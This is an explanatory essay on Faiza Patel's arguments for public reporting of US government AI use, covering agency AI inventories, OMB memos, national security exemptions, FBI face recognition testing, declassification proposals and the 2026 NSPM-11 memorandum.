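# Faiza Patel on transparency and public reporting of government AI use

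## What must US agencies disclose about their AI, and what is exempt?

Faiza Patel is senior director of the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. The center's profile *Faiza Patel* describes her as an expert on government surveillance, especially of minority communities, and on the effects of technology on civil rights. On December 6, 2023, she took part in a Senate "AI Insight Forum" on national security, one of a series held to advise senators on AI. In her written statement, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), she granted that Congress and the White House had made many government uses of AI more open. But she objected that national security had "largely been exempted from these developments", even where programs are used to watch, sort and question people inside the United States.

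Whether that complaint is fair depends on rules that two presidents, Congress and the White House budget office wrote at different times, and that are not entirely consistent.

### The duty to publish, from 2020 to today

US agencies disclose their AI mainly through AI use case inventories, which list the AI systems each agency uses or plans to use, with prescribed facts about each. President Trump created the inventories by executive order in December 2020. The order (Federal Register, 2020) gave a council of federal chief information officers 60 days to settle the format. Agencies then had 180 days to inventory their "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI, and another 120 days to publish the results "to the extent practicable". They had to repeat this every year, and the order has no end date. They also had to check their existing AI against the order's principles and plan to fix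 or retire whatever fell short.

Two years later Congress put the inventory into statute. The Advancing American AI Act, found in the U.S. Code under *Responsibility of Director*, applies to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI rules for most federal agencies. The director must require each agency to keep an inventory, share it with other agencies and release it to the public. The Act became law on December 23, 2022, gave OMB 60 days to begin, and keeps the requirement in force "for a period of 5 years" after that. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, counts the five years from February 2023. On that count, the statutory duty lapses in February 2028 unless Congress renews it.

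President Biden's October 2023 order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), added safeguards, which OMB spelled out in a March 2024 memo, M-24-10. *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, a January 2025 Just Security article by Patel's colleagues at the Brennan Center, summarized that memo. From December 2024, agencies had to use the inventory, which had begun as a catalog, to report which of their AI systems affected people's rights or safety and to explain the risks and how they were managing them. They also had to stop using any system that they could not bring up to a minimum standard.

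Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 therefore stayed in force for another ten weeks, until OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo differs considerably in tone but less in structure. Agencies must still publish a yearly inventory and apply minimum safeguards to their most consequential AI or stop using it. M-25-21 also covers the independent regulatory agencies, which Trump's 2020 order had left out.

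An ordinary agency today must therefore follow the 2020 order, the 2022 Act, M-25-21 and OMB's detailed instructions for each round. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was still revising its inventory to meet M-25-21 in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). If the Act lapses in 2028, the order and the memo will still require inventories, but a president can revoke an order with a signature, as Biden's successor did. M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish a plan for complying with OMB's AI rules every two years until 2036, eight years after the statutory basis for listing the AI itself expires.

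The latest detailed instructions, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), require two versions of each inventory. The full version went to OMB by December 22, 2025, and a public version was due on the agency's website by January 28, 2026. For each use, the form has fields for the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its start date, its vendor, the data it relies on, and any demographic variables it takes as inputs, though not every use needs every field. Agencies can report twenty everyday uses collectively, such as drafting documents or summarizing long reports. Basic and applied research is exempt unless it aims to produce an application for the agency's own use or the AI already influences decisions about individuals.

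### High-impact AI and the two kinds of assessment

For most systems, an agency only has to make an inventory entry. It has further duties for "high-impact" AI, a label that replaced M-24-10's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" in 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil liberties, privacy, access to housing or jobs, or health and safety. Vought's memo lists fifteen categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency official can rebut the presumption in writing for a particular system.

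Much depends on the loose phrase "a principal basis". The Brennan Center analysts noted that neither OMB nor DHS had explained it, and argued that on its plain wording an important factor is enough. DHS read it more narrowly in 2024, when it classed a border surveillance system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles as not rights-impacting because a human agent reviews the output. Yet the tool is meant to start a process that can end in someone's detention. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which rules out the crudest form of DHS's reasoning. But the memo also leaves room for AI to contribute to a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it, so agencies keep much of their discretion.

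Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must complete an AI impact assessment. This written analysis covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, costs, and possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies must also test the system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. The agency reports on the inventory form whether it has done these things, and the form includes a free-text field for potential impacts. The memo does not require the agency to publish the assessment itself.

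The privacy impact assessment is an older document that is easily confused with the AI impact assessment. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires one when an agency plans to collect, store or disseminate information that identifies individuals, so a benefits database may need one even if it uses no AI. An AI system that controls traffic signals may need only an AI impact assessment. Many systems of interest to Patel would need both, but the privacy assessment may not mention the AI.

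An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the safeguards for a system. The officer must find in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical agency work.

### Three overlapping exemptions

In 2023, Patel described three "interlocking" sets of exceptions when writing about the 2022 Act, Biden's order and OMB's draft of what became M-24-10.

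One exemption depends on which institution is using the AI. The Act does not apply to the intelligence community at all, and its inventory section does not apply to the Defense Department. M-25-21 keeps both exclusions. It exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum safeguards as well as the inventory, but exempts the Defense Department only from the inventory. The department's high-impact AI must still meet the safeguards unless it belongs to an intelligence element or a national security system, and the department must publish summaries of any waivers. In principle, the public could learn that the department had excused an AI system from testing without ever having seen that system in an inventory.

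Another exemption covers sensitive information. Agencies outside those two groups must publish their inventories only as far as is practicable and consistent with the protection of "sensitive law enforcement, national security, and other protected information". Patel thought this exemption "can too easily defeat transparency". It also remains in force, but OMB's 2025 instructions have narrowed it. An agency must report a sensitive system to OMB even if it leaves the system out of the public version. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. It may not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment or to conceal a violation of law.

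The broadest exemption covers national security systems, a legal category of intelligence, military and classified government systems. M-25-21 does not govern AI that is a component of one. The exemption is older than Patel's account suggests. She presented it as an addition in Biden's order, and the 2022 Act has no such exclusion, but Trump's 2020 order already excluded AI in national security systems. That order also defined them more loosely, as systems that met the statutory definition "or as determined by the agency". For inventories, the exemption rests on executive instructions and not on the Act, so a later OMB could presumably narrow it without Congress.

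Patel drew four consequences:

- The chief AI officers who oversee the evaluation of AI would have no authority over national security systems.
- Intelligence agencies and national security systems would not have to meet OMB's minimum practices for accuracy, fairness and effectiveness.
- Agencies could leave a program out of the inventory even when they had already described it in congressional testimony or a privacy impact assessment.
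- Officials could waive safeguards for sensitive systems under a standard that was easy to meet, and nobody outside would know, because agencies would not report the waivers publicly.

The first two still hold. The rules on waivers have moved closer to her position, though the standard for granting one has not changed. Agencies must now publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. If the system is secret, they must at least publish how many systems have waivers and how many requirements each waiver covers.

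The written rules now partly address Patel's point about facts already in the public domain. For a merely sensitive system, the 2025 instructions require agencies to publish every field they can release, which ought to include anything they have published elsewhere. Agencies still have no such duty for national security systems. An example examined by her Brennan Center colleagues suggests that the problem affected ordinary systems too. In its December 2024 entry for CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers, DHS wrote that information about the app's risks might be "law enforcement sensitive", although months earlier it had published a privacy impact assessment with extensive detail on the app's AI.

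National security systems have their own rules, set out in a 2024 memorandum and in NSPM-11, a 2026 memorandum. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) outlines the first, and ML Strategies, a consultancy, has summarized the second.

### Two cases on the boundary

Patel and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (Just Security, 2024) that it is often unclear which systems count as national security systems. They called the definition "extremely broad" and its limits "unclear in practice", especially for the FBI and DHS, whose work spans law enforcement, immigration and border security. They wanted the White House to publish criteria and worked examples.

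In 2020 the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, a DHS office that belongs to the intelligence community, used a social media monitoring tool called Tangles. Its maker claims that it can infer the "sentiments" people express online, and Patel reported that DHS used it to map the online footprint of protesters and their friends and family. If DHS bought such a tool today and shared it between that office and a team of criminal investigators, neither the inventory nor the safeguards would apply to the intelligence analysts' use. The investigators would owe an inventory entry, an impact assessment and the other safeguards, because social media monitoring is on the list of presumed high-impact uses, unless an official decided in writing that the output was not a principal basis for anything. Their use might also be exempt if the tool were part of a classified system.

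Leads from exempt systems can also end up in ordinary criminal cases. In *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, published in Just Security shortly after the Senate forum, Patel and Toomey wrote that DHS sends police departments thousands of unverified summaries of social media posts each year, and that these have helped to justify surveillance and sometimes prosecution.

The DHS inventory of December 2024 showed a similar split. Customs and Border Protection, the DHS agency that runs the ports of entry, listed two commercial tools that analyze social media, Babel and Fivecast ONYX. The Brennan Center analysts noticed that the intelligence office's AI was missing, and they could work out why because they knew the office belongs to the intelligence community. A gap in an inventory is usually harder to explain. The agency may not have the tool, may regard it as research or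 as part of a national security system, may have withheld it as sensitive, or may have failed to report it. OMB's form records whether an agency is withholding a use from the public, but that answer helps only people who can see the full version.

DHS's Automated Targeting System uses secret algorithms to pick out travelers for closer scrutiny, and it is unclear how far M-25-21's rules for high-impact AI apply to it. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country. That category does not include US citizens coming home. Screening them would have to fall under a separate category for risk assessments "in law enforcement contexts", which may or may not include airport inspections. Officers also weigh the software's result alongside other information, so the agency can argue that the result is not a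 principal basis for the decision. Any part of the system that draws on classified intelligence may be a national security system, which the memo does not cover.

DHS did list a component of this software, Passenger Targeting and Vetting, in its 2024 inventory. That is evidence against the fear that agencies would label whole border programs as national security systems. But the entry had only stock wording about risks "identified and mitigated", and the details may have been too sensitive to release. A traveler who read it would learn that the software exists and that DHS had tested it, but not whether other parts of the system were missing because they contain no AI or because they are exempt.

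## What does Patel want agencies to publish, and why?

In April 2024, Patel and Toomey argued in Just Security that transparency is "in some ways even more necessary" for security systems than for other government AI, although the rules require less of it there. Patel gives three reasons across several texts. Her first reason is that people whom these systems judge rarely find out and so cannot object. For example, a traveler whom the Automated Targeting System picks out for a search may never learn that software was involved. She also argues that the public has seen little evidence that the tools work, and that secrecy has already damaged public trust in the agencies once.

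### People who cannot object

Americans on the No Fly List can get the government to confirm their listing, but it may withhold its reasons and evidence. People on other watchlists, and people whom risk-scoring software flags at the border, cannot get even that confirmation. These facts come from *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024), a joint submission to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. The submission also cites a finding that 70 percent of the US persons who sued over their No Fly listing came off the list during the lawsuit. This suggests that a challenge makes a difference when someone can bring one, though it doesn't measure the list's error rate, since people with strong cases are more likely to sue.

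In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Just Security, 2026), Patel adds that an analyst may reasonably fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. If the person affected cannot complain, the analyst has no opposing incentive.

Still, this does not directly support publishing inventories, since an inventory would disclose that a system exists but not why an officer searched a particular traveler's bags. To help people in that position, Patel asked the Senate to make DHS, the FBI and similar agencies review their redress procedures and build better ones, which the attorney general would have to approve. Publication is more of a substitute, since it lets lawyers, researchers and legislators examine the system as a whole when the people it flags cannot examine their own cases.

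### What the government's own reviews found

In her Senate statement Patel said that the Brennan Center had found "scant publicly available evidence" that many security AI tools are effective. Her best support is a run of official reviews of social media screening:

- In 2016, DHS concluded that refugees' social media "did not yield clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for applicants whom other checks had marked as potential threats.
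- In 2017, the DHS inspector general found that the department had not measured whether its pilot programs worked.
- In 2021, the DHS general counsel's office reported that officers who searched social media for emerging threats had gathered "information of limited value".
- Intelligence officials who used social media handles to vet visa applicants concluded that the handles added "no value" to the process.

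The ACLU and Brennan Center date that last finding to 2021. They add that a year earlier, the White House office that approves government forms refused to let DHS collect more social media identifiers from travelers and immigrants because DHS had not shown that the information was useful.

Patel's case is stronger because government officials reached these conclusions about government programs. But the reviews all predate the large language models that agencies are now adopting, and a better tool might find what earlier ones missed. It might also produce more false alarms, since software often misreads irony and slang. So the reviews are a better reason to ask for proof that AI screening works than to conclude that it fails. Agencies may also have favorable studies that they haven't released, and Patel's request would cover those too.

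Some tools may be impossible to validate properly. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Just Security, 2026), Patel points out that if a model flags someone who never carries out an attack, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack. An efficacy study of threat prediction could therefore never establish a definite accuracy rate.

Face recognition is easier to test, because testers can check whether a photo shows the right person, and that makes the FBI's record harder to excuse. *FBI Face Recognition Technology*, a May 2016 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the system that searches the bureau's criminal photo database. The FBI required the system to find a person who was in the database at least 85 percent of the time. In a test on 926,000 photos, the system included the right person among 50 candidates 86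 percent of the time. The FBI also set a 20 percent limit on false positives, which are searches that wrongly match someone to the database, but it never tested whether the system met that limit. Officials said the limit was irrelevant because the system produced leads, not identifications. GAO replied that both rates are necessary to judge accuracy, since a system can usually find more correct matches by returning more false ones as well.

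Patel told the Senate in 2023 that the FBI had tested the detection rate in only one scenario, but that was out of date. GAO's *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016), the page where GAO tracks its recommendations from the audit, records a 2017 test in which the system met the detection requirement for every list length from 2 to 50. Her complaint about false positives was still valid, because the 2017 testers did not specifically measure how often the system matched people wrongly, though they did describe how database size would affect false positives. GAO closed the recommendation anyway, partly because human specialists review the candidates.

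### The lesson of 2013

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Patel and Toomey recall in Just Security that intelligence officials later acknowledged they had badly damaged public trust by failing to disclose basic facts about the agency's activities. The officials promised to disclose much more. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, published a similar account by a former NSA chief risk officer, who describes "a loss of trust by the American public" and calls transparency the foundation for trust.

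Congress first restricted the phone records program and then ended it, so secrecy did not protect the program in the end. An intelligence official could argue that secrecy did help, because the public objected to the collection as well as the secrecy, and earlier disclosure might only have ended the program sooner. Patel would presumably accept that result, since she and Toomey treat democratic consent as a goal in itself, and people cannot consent to a program they have never heard of.

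### The proposed inventory

Patel and Toomey wrote their April 2024 proposal for the Biden White House while it was drafting its memorandum on national security AI. They wanted each agency to list the AI systems it considered national security systems and submit the list to a designated authority, such as the Defense Department or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each agency would also have to publish its list of unclassified systems.

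Each entry would first explain how the system relies on AI "or other forms of automation". That wording covers simpler systems too, because a basic set of secret rules can send a traveler to a search room as easily as machine learning can. The agency would then give the purpose for which it designed the system and any changes since. Separately, it would state what it and other agencies use the system for, including law enforcement and immigration. Listing purpose and use separately would reveal when an agency had acquired a tool for foreign intelligence and later lent it to immigration officers.

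The entry would also describe how staff interact with the system. Agencies often defend a tool by saying that a human makes the final decision, and outsiders can judge that defense only if they know what the human sees and does. A summary of the training data, with the categories of inputs and outputs, would let readers ask whether the system was trained on data about people like those it now assesses. The last fields would cover privacy protections and risks to civil rights and liberties.

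Patel and Toomey wanted narrow, public criteria for what counts as a national security system, so that agencies could not use the label to escape OMB's rules. Agencies would have to record why each system met the criteria. OMB would review the label for unclassified systems, the director of national intelligence for classified intelligence systems, and the Defense Department for classified military ones. Any system that failed the review would come under OMB's ordinary rules.

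That last arrangement is weaker than it looks because the Defense Department would review its own systems. Three months later, the ACLU and Brennan Center proposed a more independent review, asking PCLOB to catalog the AI systems used in counterterrorism and related work, record the reason for each designation and report on how agencies were interpreting the definition.

### Documents to publish outright

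An inventory entry is only a summary. For unclassified systems, Patel and Toomey also wanted agencies to publish:

- impact assessments, which agencies can now keep to themselves
- efficacy studies, which would show whether the agency had tested the tool and what it found
- the policies that govern the tool's use
- legal memoranda, which would show what the agency's lawyers think the law allows

They acknowledged in Just Security that parts of this might go beyond what OMB asked of ordinary agencies, but said the severe consequences that security systems can have for people in the United States justified it. The same documents for classified systems would be reviewed to decide what the agency could release.

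By July 2026 Patel thought the list was too short. After President Trump rescinded Biden's security memorandum on June 5, she turned to Congress instead. In Just Security, she asked for a law requiring agencies to disclose how their language models are trained, how they perform and how they affect Americans. Agencies would also have to show that their existing privacy rules still work when they use a model to search.

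Patel's example of a rule that might not work when agencies use AI is the one on searching communications that the NSA collects under Section 702, a foreign surveillance law. When an analyst types in an American's name or email address, special restrictions apply and the system logs the search term. A language model matches on meaning, so an analyst who asks it who is organizing a protest can get an American's name without typing one, and the search may never trigger the restrictions. If the agency published only its policy, readers would see an accurate description of the safeguard but wouldn't learn that it might do very little in these searches.

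### An entry for FBI face recognition

The FBI's system is a useful test of the proposal because GAO has already published much of the information. The table uses GAO's facts, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and an actual entry would need current ones.

| Field | What the FBI would have to state |
|---|---|
| Use of AI | Software compares a submitted photo with the database and ranks the closest faces |
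| Purpose and changes | Leads for criminal investigations; pilot from December 2011, full operation from April 2015, then each significant update |
| Actual uses | Searches by the FBI and by police in states with access (seven in December 2015), plus any intelligence uses |
| Training data | Where the vendor's training photos came from and whom they show |
| Inputs and outputs | A photo, perhaps from a surveillance camera, goes in; 2 to 50 candidates come out, from over 30 million photos |
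| Staff role | FBI specialists review candidates and send agents one or two at most; state and local police review their own lists |
| Privacy protections | Who may search and for what reasons, and what audits of users have found |
| Risks | Wrong matches, any difference in error rates by race or sex, and use against protesters |

Training data would probably be the hardest field to fill in because, as Patel notes, vendors generally treat it as proprietary and may refuse to share it even with the government. The field for actual uses might be the most revealing. The FBI has disclosed that it runs face searches in "assessments", which agents can open without suspecting anyone of a crime. Readers would not expect that if the listed use were only "criminal investigations".

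The impact assessment would have to put the 86 percent detection rate in context. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are all in the database, and ask for 50 candidates each time. The right person appears on 860 of the lists. If each person has only one photo in the database, the other 49,140 of the 50,000 photos returned show somebody else. The FBI therefore had a point, because a list of 50 faces will consist almost entirely of wrong ones however good the software is. How often a wrong face gets past the human reviewer and becomes a lead matters more, and nobody can work that out from the detection rate.

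A useful assessment would give that number, broken down by race and sex, and the detection rate for each list length. It would also report accuracy on the full database, since a search through 30 million photos will turn up more lookalikes than a test on 926,000. To show a benefit, the FBI would have to say how many searches produced a lead that proved correct.

The FBI's use of Clearview AI, a company that collects face photos from the internet, would need its own entry. Patel's Senate statement cites GAO's 2023 finding that almost none of the FBI staff using Clearview had been trained to use it. Swift and Dinzeo (2025) reported in *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says* that PCLOB now counts Clearview among the bureau's key tools.

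### Speed, China and evasion

Most of the technology executives and former officials at the 2023 Senate forum wanted security agencies to adopt AI quickly. Patel and Toomey replied in Just Security that those agencies should meet the same baseline standards as the rest of government. They wrote that any exception should be narrow, public, and justified by a specific security need. This puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants an exception, but it does not address how much delay the standards would cause.

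The FBI's experience gives a rough idea of how much work reporting would take. GAO said that the bureau could have measured false positives with the same test and photos it used to measure the detection rate, so the extra work would have been modest. Paperwork can cause delays, however. Justice Department officials told GAO that lengthy revisions had held up the FBI's privacy assessments. After the department introduced a template and limited its review mainly to legal sufficiency, approvals rose from five in one year to nineteen in the next, partly because it reviewed the documents less thoroughly. Patel (2025) argued in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that the paperwork would also have a benefit, because agencies would almost certainly need their internal privacy and civil rights staff to help prepare detailed disclosures, which would give those staff more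 influence.

The same essay reviews a book by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who describes a bipartisan consensus in Washington that AI is key to winning a new cold war with China. Patel also notes that AI companies often warn that regulation would hamper innovation. She does not answer the point about China directly. One answer is that competition is a reason to want tools that work, and an agency that has not measured its tools' errors cannot know whether they work. But rivalry is also a reason to hide a military system's limits from Chinese intelligence. That concern is much weaker for software that screens passengers at an American airport.

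The government withholds its reasons for No Fly listings on national security and law enforcement grounds, and disclosing how a system works could help people avoid it. Patel and Toomey accept that some operational details must stay secret. The risk of evasion depends on what is disclosed. A smuggler could use a list of the exact records that a screening system reads to keep those records clean, but would have almost no use for its false positive rate. Patel and Toomey asked only for categories of inputs, which might reveal that the system looks at travel history without revealing which trips lead to a search.

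## How would she disclose classified AI programs, and who would check what stays secret?

Patel and Toomey accept that agencies cannot publish most classified documents in full. They proposed in Just Security in April 2024 that agencies release information about secret AI in layers, starting with the documents themselves and ending with yearly statistics.

### From redacted documents to yearly statistics

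The process would start with mandatory declassification review, in which officials examine a secret document and decide which parts to release. Agencies would have to review the same types of records that they would publish outright for unclassified systems. But only the review is mandatory, so an agency could examine an efficacy study, conclude that every page was too sensitive and release nothing.

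Patel and Toomey would limit that freedom somewhat. If redactions might make an important document unintelligible, the agency would have to write an unclassified summary. Agencies would also have to declassify key facts about each system's existence, nature, functioning and effects "to the greatest extent practicable", especially for systems that affect people in the United States. They should be able to release general rules and legal analyses even when operational details stay secret. The FBI, for example, could publish its lawyers' view of when agents may use face recognition on a crowd, without revealing which crowds they have photographed.

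Each agency would then issue an annual report on its national security AI. It would cover the decisions staff make using each system, error rates and thresholds, inputs and outputs, who has access, and the policies that protect privacy and civil rights. Agencies already publish privacy notices about some of these systems, but each notice generally describes only one, so readers struggle to see how several work together. Patel and Toomey model the annual report on the data mining reports that agencies must produce about counterterrorism programs, though they complain that those reports often lack detail.

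For systems that affect the rights or safety of people in the United States, the annual report would include statistics on the nature and scale of the effects. Agencies would probably find this aggregate disclosure the easiest kind to accept, but the public can learn little from totals alone. GAO reported in October 2026 that the Defense Department had counted 378 AI use cases as of February. That count shows that the department uses a lot of AI, but not whether any of the 378 uses affects Americans. Patel and Toomey want both totals and facts about each system.

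### Two precedents from surveillance law

The main precedent is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews government requests for intelligence surveillance, mostly in secret. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence must review the court's significant opinions for release. The published versions typically describe a surveillance program, any violations of the rules and the court's legal reasoning, with some passages blacked out. In her 2025 review of Ashley Deeks's book, Patel argued that these opinions have made the public much better able to judge whether surveillance is legal. She wrote that since the government could release opinions about programs it had long hidden, it can probably release more about AI than people assume.

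Since April 2024 the law has set a 180-day deadline for reviewing such opinions, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). An ODNI press release (2026) shows that the government took almost all of that time in two recent cases. On February 20, 2025, the court refused a request to use its surveillance powers against drug trafficking, and the government published the order on August 19, exactly 180 days later. The government took 178 days to publish a March 2025 decision renewing other surveillance. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that officials time publication to the deadline. Patel and Toomey's proposal for AI records has no deadline, and it probably needs one.

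The court precedent also differs from their proposal in that judges from outside the agencies write the opinions, and they can record violations an agency would rather not discuss. Agencies write their own AI impact assessments, so even a complete release would contain only what their staff chose to examine.

The other precedent is ODNI's annual report of surveillance statistics, published since 2014. Its latest figures cover 2025, and most concern Section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. "US persons" here means citizens, permanent residents and certain US organizations.

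| What ODNI counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets under Section 702 (estimate) | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms about US persons used by the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Search terms about US persons used by the FBI | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Identities of US persons that the NSA revealed at another agency's request | 12,873 | 24,487 |

The number of revealed identities nearly doubled, an increase ODNI attributes to a single intelligence report about foreign hackers who were trying to break into critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, the total would look alarming and mislead people. A count of foreign targets also doesn't show how many Americans exchanged messages with them. An AI version would need the same kind of explanation, and someone would have to choose figures that measure the effect people care about.

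### A hypothetical screening model

In this invented example, DHS runs a classified model that uses airline records and intelligence reports to give every passenger flying to the United States a risk score from 0 to 100. Officers inspect most passengers who score above 80. Patel and Toomey do not say exactly what DHS could withhold in such a case, so the right-hand column is a guess.

| Layer | What DHS publishes | What it withholds |
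|---|---|---|
| Declassification review | The impact assessment and legal memorandum, with redactions | Passages that would expose intelligence sources |
| Unclassified summary | The method and results of an efficacy study that was unreadable after redaction | Test cases based on real suspects |
| Key facts | The model exists, scores all passengers and leads to inspections; the rules officers must follow | The names of secret databases and the weight of each input |
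| Annual report | Error rates, categories of data, who can see the scores | The exact cut-off, perhaps |
| Yearly statistics | 100 million passengers scored, 200,000 flagged, 150,000 inspected (50,000 of them US persons), 300 arrested or refused entry | Breakdowns so small that they would reveal an investigation |

A reader could work out from these figures that one inspection in 500 led to an arrest or refusal. Whether that is a good result depends on what officers would have found by choosing passengers at random. The model is almost useless if random inspections would have led to 290 arrests or refusals, but it helps a great deal if they would have led to ten. DHS would therefore have to publish this comparison as well as the total, and the efficacy study would be the natural place for it.

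Patel and Toomey ask for "error rates and thresholds" without saying how precise the thresholds should be. A smuggler who learns that the threshold is a score of 80 gains almost nothing, because smugglers cannot calculate their own scores. But some screening systems use simple rules, such as flagging anyone who pays cash for a ticket within two days of departure. Publishing that threshold would tell smugglers how to avoid being flagged. A sensible compromise would be to publish the error rates that result from the threshold and give the threshold itself to an overseer with a security clearance. The public would lose little, since a threshold of 80 means nothing to travelers.

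It is also unclear what would have to be reported. Patel raised this problem in response to Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer who wants the executive to notify Congress of certain national security AI decisions. Deeks models this on the rules for covert action and on the War Powers Resolution, under which presidents report on the use of military force. Patel objected that these rules assume separate, identifiable actions. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously in the background, so Congress would have to decide which AI-assisted decisions or incidents require a notice.

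Her proposal for yearly statistics has the same problem. If the hypothetical model updates each passenger's score ten times before a flight, DHS could report a billion scores, 100 million passengers or 150,000 inspections. The number of inspections is the most useful because it counts something that happened to people. But it includes inspections that officers would have done anyway, so it overstates the model's influence.

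ODNI has had to make similar choices. It counts the renewal of a surveillance order as a new order but doesn't count amendments, and one "target" can be a person, a group or a foreign power. Such rules are somewhat arbitrary, but readers can compare years as long as ODNI doesn't change the rules. New technology can still make a count less meaningful. If analysts start asking a language model questions instead of typing names, the number of search terms about US persons could stay flat while analysts read more of those people's messages.

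Counting consequences works well for airport searches, which are distinct events, but less well for a military system that continually reorders a commander's list of threats. Congress could ask for notice when the military first deploys such a system, changes it substantially or finds that it contributed to a serious mistake. That would make reporting manageable, though Congress would hear little about a system that worked badly without causing an obvious incident.

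### Biden's memorandum and its replacement

The Biden administration adopted parts of this approach in its October 2024 national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies had to inventory their high-impact national security AI each year. An accompanying framework banned some uses and required safeguards for others, including watchlisting and many domestic uses of face recognition.

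In expert reactions published by Just Security, Patel commended the administration for addressing the subject and welcomed a requirement to check the quality of the data behind each tool. But she thought most of the bans were very narrow. One prohibited targeting people "solely" for exercising constitutional rights, but an agency can usually point to some other factor.

Her main complaint was that the work would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Agencies did not have to publish their inventories, and the public could not tell which programs came under the memorandum and which came under OMB's rules. Agencies did have to publish the total number of waivers they granted, but the public could not tell from that total whether the waivers were for translation tools or watchlisting systems. Privacy and civil liberties officials also had to cover waivers in their annual reports. Patel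 said she would wait to see those reports because such reports had often been "sanitized".

By July 2025, Patel was suggesting that agencies put the inventories required by the memorandum through declassification review, publish unclassified summaries, or both, and that Congress could make them do so. The memorandum also required agencies' AI oversight staff to write annual reports with public versions, and she wanted those to reveal as much as possible. Her proposal was modest, since agencies already had to produce the documents and would only have had to prepare them for release. She was "not optimistic" about how much agencies would disclose voluntarily.

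The plan depended on a document that a president could withdraw. Patel warned in October 2024 that nothing guaranteed the rules would survive a new administration, and President Trump replaced them on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, noted in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no equivalent of Biden's framework, which banned some uses, listed high-impact ones and set minimum safeguards.

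NSPM-11 does not require agencies to keep an AI inventory or to publish waiver totals or annual reports. It forbids them to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Agencies must report some decisions to the president's advisers, such as exceptions that let them keep working with a contractor whose conduct conflicts with the memorandum, but the public has no right to see those reports. Officials may publish new methods for testing national security AI "where appropriate", which could help outsiders understand the tests but would not reveal how any system performed.

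A fuller reporting system could still return. NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to write a policy for AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements". The policy should follow M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". If it followed that memo closely, agencies would again have to keep inventories and publish information about waivers. But "reporting" may only mean reports within the government. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, and its members include the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence. No public version of the policy seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

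Some experts see less of a break. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, includes separate assessments by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" and welcomes the emphasis on human responsibility, though he questions whether people will trust this White House to apply it. Nguyen approves of the testing requirements. Both may be right about how the military manages its tools, but the change in disclosure is much larger, because NSPM-11 doesn't guarantee the public even the few facts that the 2024 memorandum did, or any others.

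Patel does not appear to have published a detailed response to NSPM-11.

### An overseer who can see the secrets

Even generous declassification would leave much of the hypothetical screening model secret, so someone outside DHS would have to check the secret parts. Patel doubts that an agency's own civil liberties staff can do this, partly because of their record at DHS. In Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, she and Toomey proposed an independent authority modeled on PCLOB. Congress could expand PCLOB or create a new body.

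The authority would cover all AI in national security systems. PCLOB's mandate is limited to counterterrorism, which could leave out AI that the government uses to monitor protesters or to look for foreign spies. The authority would also have an explicit duty to protect civil rights and would examine a system from the decision to deploy it through every later change. If it found that the need for a system did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, it could recommend that the agency stop using it, but could not order it to stop.

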